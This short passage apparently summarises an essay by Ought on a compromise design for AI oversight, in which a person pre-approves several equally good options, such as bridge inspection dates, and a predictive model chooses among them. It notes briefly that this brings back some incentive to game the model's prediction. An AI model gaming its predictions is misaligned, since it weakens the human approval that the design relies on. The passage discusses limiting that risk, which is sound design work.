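Ought's essay also describes a compromise, using the example of a business adviser. A person first picks several actions that look about equally good in advance, and a model that predicts long-term results then chooses among them. For the bridge, the engineer might approve inspections after six, nine or twelve months and let a model trained on past cracks choose the date. That would bring back some incentive to game the model's prediction, but only among dates she had already approved.
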